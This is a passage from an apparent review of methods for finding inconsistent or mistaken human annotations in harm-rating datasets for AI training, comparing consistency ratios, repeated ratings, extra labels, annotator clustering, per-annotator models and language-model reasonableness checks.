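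In the table, a rating goes against expectations if it differs by more than 30 points between equivalent prompts, or if it makes the less harmful prompt more than 15 points worse:

| Subject | First and second prompt | More harmful prompt | Average ratings | Against expectations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | Executives' degrees; the CEO's degree | Neither | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding flaws in an app | A security researcher's methods; a student's question | Neither | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
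| Nuclear reactor | Ignoring alarms; suppressing automatic shutdown | Neither | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |
| Gaining children's trust online | Under 12; aged 14 to 16 | First | 85.9 and 79.5 | 3% |
| School records | Grades; wider personal details | Second | 28.4 and 51.1 | 7% |
| Cruelty to a cat | Tormenting it; injuring it over several days | Second | 68.2 and 74.2 | 10% |
| Objects used for self-injury | With a stated wish to avoid the risks; without one | Second | 63.1 and 68.4 | 11% |

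The 35.7% rate counts any gap of 15 points, even if the annotator gave the more harmful prompt the higher rating. That was the case for about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" ratings, so these annotators had noticed a difference that the researchers also saw. For the three equivalent pairs, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

One annotator rated the two reactor prompts 100 and 0. But annotators as a group also rated the first prompt about 15 points higher, which suggests that the difference in wording changed the meaning for many people. The first asks how to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the second asks for a plan to maximise power output, which sounds more like engineering. For the prompts about finding flaws in an app, the average ratings were almost equal, although 22% of people rated them more than 30 points apart. Some people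 must have rated the first higher and others the second, which looks more like unstable judgment.

Embedding similarity is an especially poor guide to whether two PluriHarms prompts are equivalent, because of how Li and colleagues built the dataset. A language model wrote 11 versions of each original prompt, all on the same topic but ranging from harmless to clearly harmful. The final set includes at most two versions of any original, so some of the closest prompts may differ in harm by design.

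Closer prompts also didn't get noticeably more consistent ratings. Lowering the similarity threshold from 0.7 to 0.6 adds 2,327 comparisons, of which 37.7% were inconsistent, compared with 35.7% of those above 0.7. No pair reached 0.8. Comparing an annotator's ratings with each other avoids assuming that different people would give the same answer, but it still assumes that similar prompts deserve the same answer from that annotator.

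### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure to find out how inconsistent annotators affect harm ratings. Three language models assigned the PluriHarms prompts to 36 themes, such as child harm and privacy, and the researchers kept the assignments that all three agreed on. They then calculated, for each annotator and each theme with at least five prompts,

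inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance of random groups of the person's ratings.

A ratio near 1 means the annotator's ratings vary about as much within a theme as across random prompts. An annotator with a low ratio counts as consistent.

Annotators with higher average ratios tended to give lower harm ratings (correlation −0.65). The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. According to the paper, filtering out the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

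The appendix reports a smaller effect. In a simulation with panels of five annotators, the verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when the panels came only from the more consistent half of annotators, and on 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. These counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, so the paper's main figure may combine them.

Some changes could also be due to chance, because small panels often disagree about borderline prompts. If 60% of people consider a prompt harmful, the majority of a random panel of five will reach the opposite verdict 32% of the time. Removing a random half of the annotators would show how many verdicts change by chance.

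The ratio also counts careful distinctions as inconsistency. Suppose five prompts about children range from a parent's innocent question to a request for help with abuse. An annotator who rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 has a variance of 800. One who rates all five 100 has a variance of zero and looks perfectly consistent, as long as their ratings of other prompts vary.

Annotators who rate nearly everything at the top of the scale can pass the 15-point test simply because no two ratings between 86 and 100 are 15 points apart. They don't automatically get a low ratio, because their random groups also have little variance. But annotators who give top ratings to whole themes and lower ratings elsewhere do get low ratios. They would also tend to have high average ratings, so the correlation of −0.65 doesn't prove that permissive annotators have less stable views.

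Annotators' demographic, political and psychological characteristics explained little of the inconsistency, and none was statistically significant at the 5% level. About half of the remaining variance was between themes and only 11% between annotators, as one would expect if the ratio mostly reflects how varied the prompts in a theme are. This is also a reason not to exclude annotators based on their average ratio, since the same person can look consistent on one theme and inconsistent on another.

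Filtering by this ratio makes the majority verdict stricter whether or not the permissive judgments were sincere. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is unknown whether this filtering improves reward models.

Asking people to rate the same item twice is a better test than comparing their ratings of similar items, because it doesn't depend on embeddings or themes. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 judgments at 50 cents each adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

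They also recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is a third or more of the roughly 45 items a typical PRISM participant rated. Even 20 repeats give only a rough estimate, because someone who changes 20% of their answers in the long run could easily change anywhere from one to seven of those 20.

Repeated ratings don't reveal mistakes that a person makes every time. For example, the annotator that Chew and colleagues imagined, who finds sarcasm offensive but keeps missing it, would pass the test.

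### Reviewing flags and collecting more labels

Developers can also protect minority judgments in other ways, each of which misses a different kind of error:

| Safeguard | Main cost | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Human review of flagged labels | Time spent on every flag, including false alarms | Errors without a flag |
| More labels for contested items | Several extra judgments per item | Mistakes that most annotators make |
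| Grouping annotators | A common set of items that everyone labels | Mistakes that a whole group makes |
| A model of each annotator | Many labels from each person | Mistakes that one person makes consistently |
| Asking a language model if a label is reasonable | At least one model query per label | Careless answers that happen to be plausible |

Desmond and colleagues call human review the most effective way to deal with suspicious labels, but comparatively expensive. Their results suggest that detectors flag many of the same correct labels regardless of how many errors a dataset contains. Reviewers of a fairly clean dataset would therefore spend most of their time on false alarms. In Zhu and colleagues' audit, annotators rejected more than half of the proposed changes to toxicity labels.

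When a joke is contested, a reviewer should be able to record a reasonable disagreement without changing the label, so that the reviewer's opinion doesn't replace the annotator's.

Collecting more labels for an item shows how opinion on it is divided. In VariErr, counting how many of the four annotators had chosen a label was better at finding errors than any method that used only the texts and labels. A developer can save money by collecting more labels only for flagged items. If a method flags 5% of 100,000 items, collecting four more labels for each flagged item would take 20,000 labels, compared with 400,000 for the whole dataset.

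Extra labels from other people can't show whether the original annotator meant their answer. To find out, the developer has to ask the same person again without showing them the first answer. Keeping the full distribution of votes preserves minority judgments, and a distributional reward model can learn from that distribution.

### Grouping and modelling annotators

A program can also cluster annotators instead of texts. It represents each person by a vector of their labels on a common set of items and groups people whose vectors are close. It then compares each label with labels from the same group, so when someone labels a religious joke harmful, matching labels from others who find such jokes harmful count as support. When annotators disagree in stable patterns, Chew and colleagues suggest training models on each cluster's distribution of labels.

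Comparing annotators with each other requires them to have labelled many of the same items. Everyone in PluriHarms rated the same 150 prompts, but PRISM participants wrote their own, so their items overlap very little. Two people who each label 200 texts drawn at random from a pool of 10,000 will share only about four. Giving 1,000 annotators a common set of 50 items would solve this, but it would require 50,000 judgments.

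Chew and colleagues warn that a group's members may agree because they share a misleading shortcut. Comparing their labels would then not reveal the mistake. There is also little evidence that grouping helps with safety labels. VariErr has too few annotators to form useful clusters. *NUTMEG* used known groups instead of discovering them, and its filtered labels gave no significant improvement for offensiveness.

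A model of each annotator can predict how that person would rate an item. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 100 ratings from one person, its predictions for 50 other prompts were off by 19.6 points on average. When they gave it the average ratings of all annotators instead, the error was 25.4 points. Individual ratings therefore contain useful information that is lost in averaging. But an average error of nearly 20 points is too large to reliably identify a single rating that is off by 15 points. GPT-5 did about equally well, though newer models might do better.

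In *Noise Correction on Subjective Datasets*, Jinadu and Ding (2023) trained BERT with a separate output for each annotator. They used the loss to estimate the probability that a label is wrong, then trained on a mixture of the recorded label and the model's own prediction. They found that high losses were associated with minority opinions, so the simplest version of this correction can erase those opinions.

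They therefore added a setting, ψ, that controls how much the model's guess counts. Suppose an annotator labelled a post "hate", w is 0.8, and the model gives "hate" a probability of 0.1 for that annotator. With ψ = 1, the mixture gives "hate" a probability of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. With ψ = 0.5, the guess counts half as much, and the probability is (0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1) / 0.6 = 0.40. A lower ψ protects dissenting annotators more, but it also makes mistakes harder to detect.

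Jinadu and Ding found only a weak separation between labels that agreed with the majority and labels that didn't, although they describe it as clear. In a dataset of posts from the social network Gab, 55% of the low-loss labels matched the majority, compared with 49% of the high-loss labels. Eighteen people labelled the dataset's 27,665 posts, with at least three labels per post, so each person gave an unusually large number of labels, more than 4,600 on average.

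### Asking a language model whether a label is reasonable

Researchers can use a language model to check whether a label is reasonable, even if the model would assign a different one. *Humans Hallucinate Too* (Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls a label reasonable if someone who would choose a different one could still accept the reasoning behind it.

The method puts the text and its recorded label into the prompt as the first worked example, then prompts the model to label the same text. If the model gives a different label, the method flags the recorded one and suggests the new one as a correction. This relies on the assumption that the model will usually repeat a plausible label it has just seen, even if it would otherwise have given another.

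On a dataset of emotions in tweets, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B copied the recorded labels much more often than random ones. When given a random label, they produced answers closer to the recorded label than to the random one. Smaller models were more likely to copy any label they were given. Asking the models directly whether a label was reasonable worked less well, and only GPT-4o mini accepted enough of the recorded labels while rejecting random ones.

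The models rejected combined labels more often than individual annotators' labels, which suggests that the method doesn't simply enforce the majority view. But random labels are easier to reject than people's mistakes, and only one of the four datasets was about harm. A model may also reject a sincere view that it fails to classify as reasonable.

The method is least useful for careless answers on contested items. If an annotator considers a religious joke harmless but clicks "harmful" by mistake, the label is still reasonable because other people sincerely consider the joke harmful. Comparing the label with the annotator's own labels on similar jokes could reveal the mistake.
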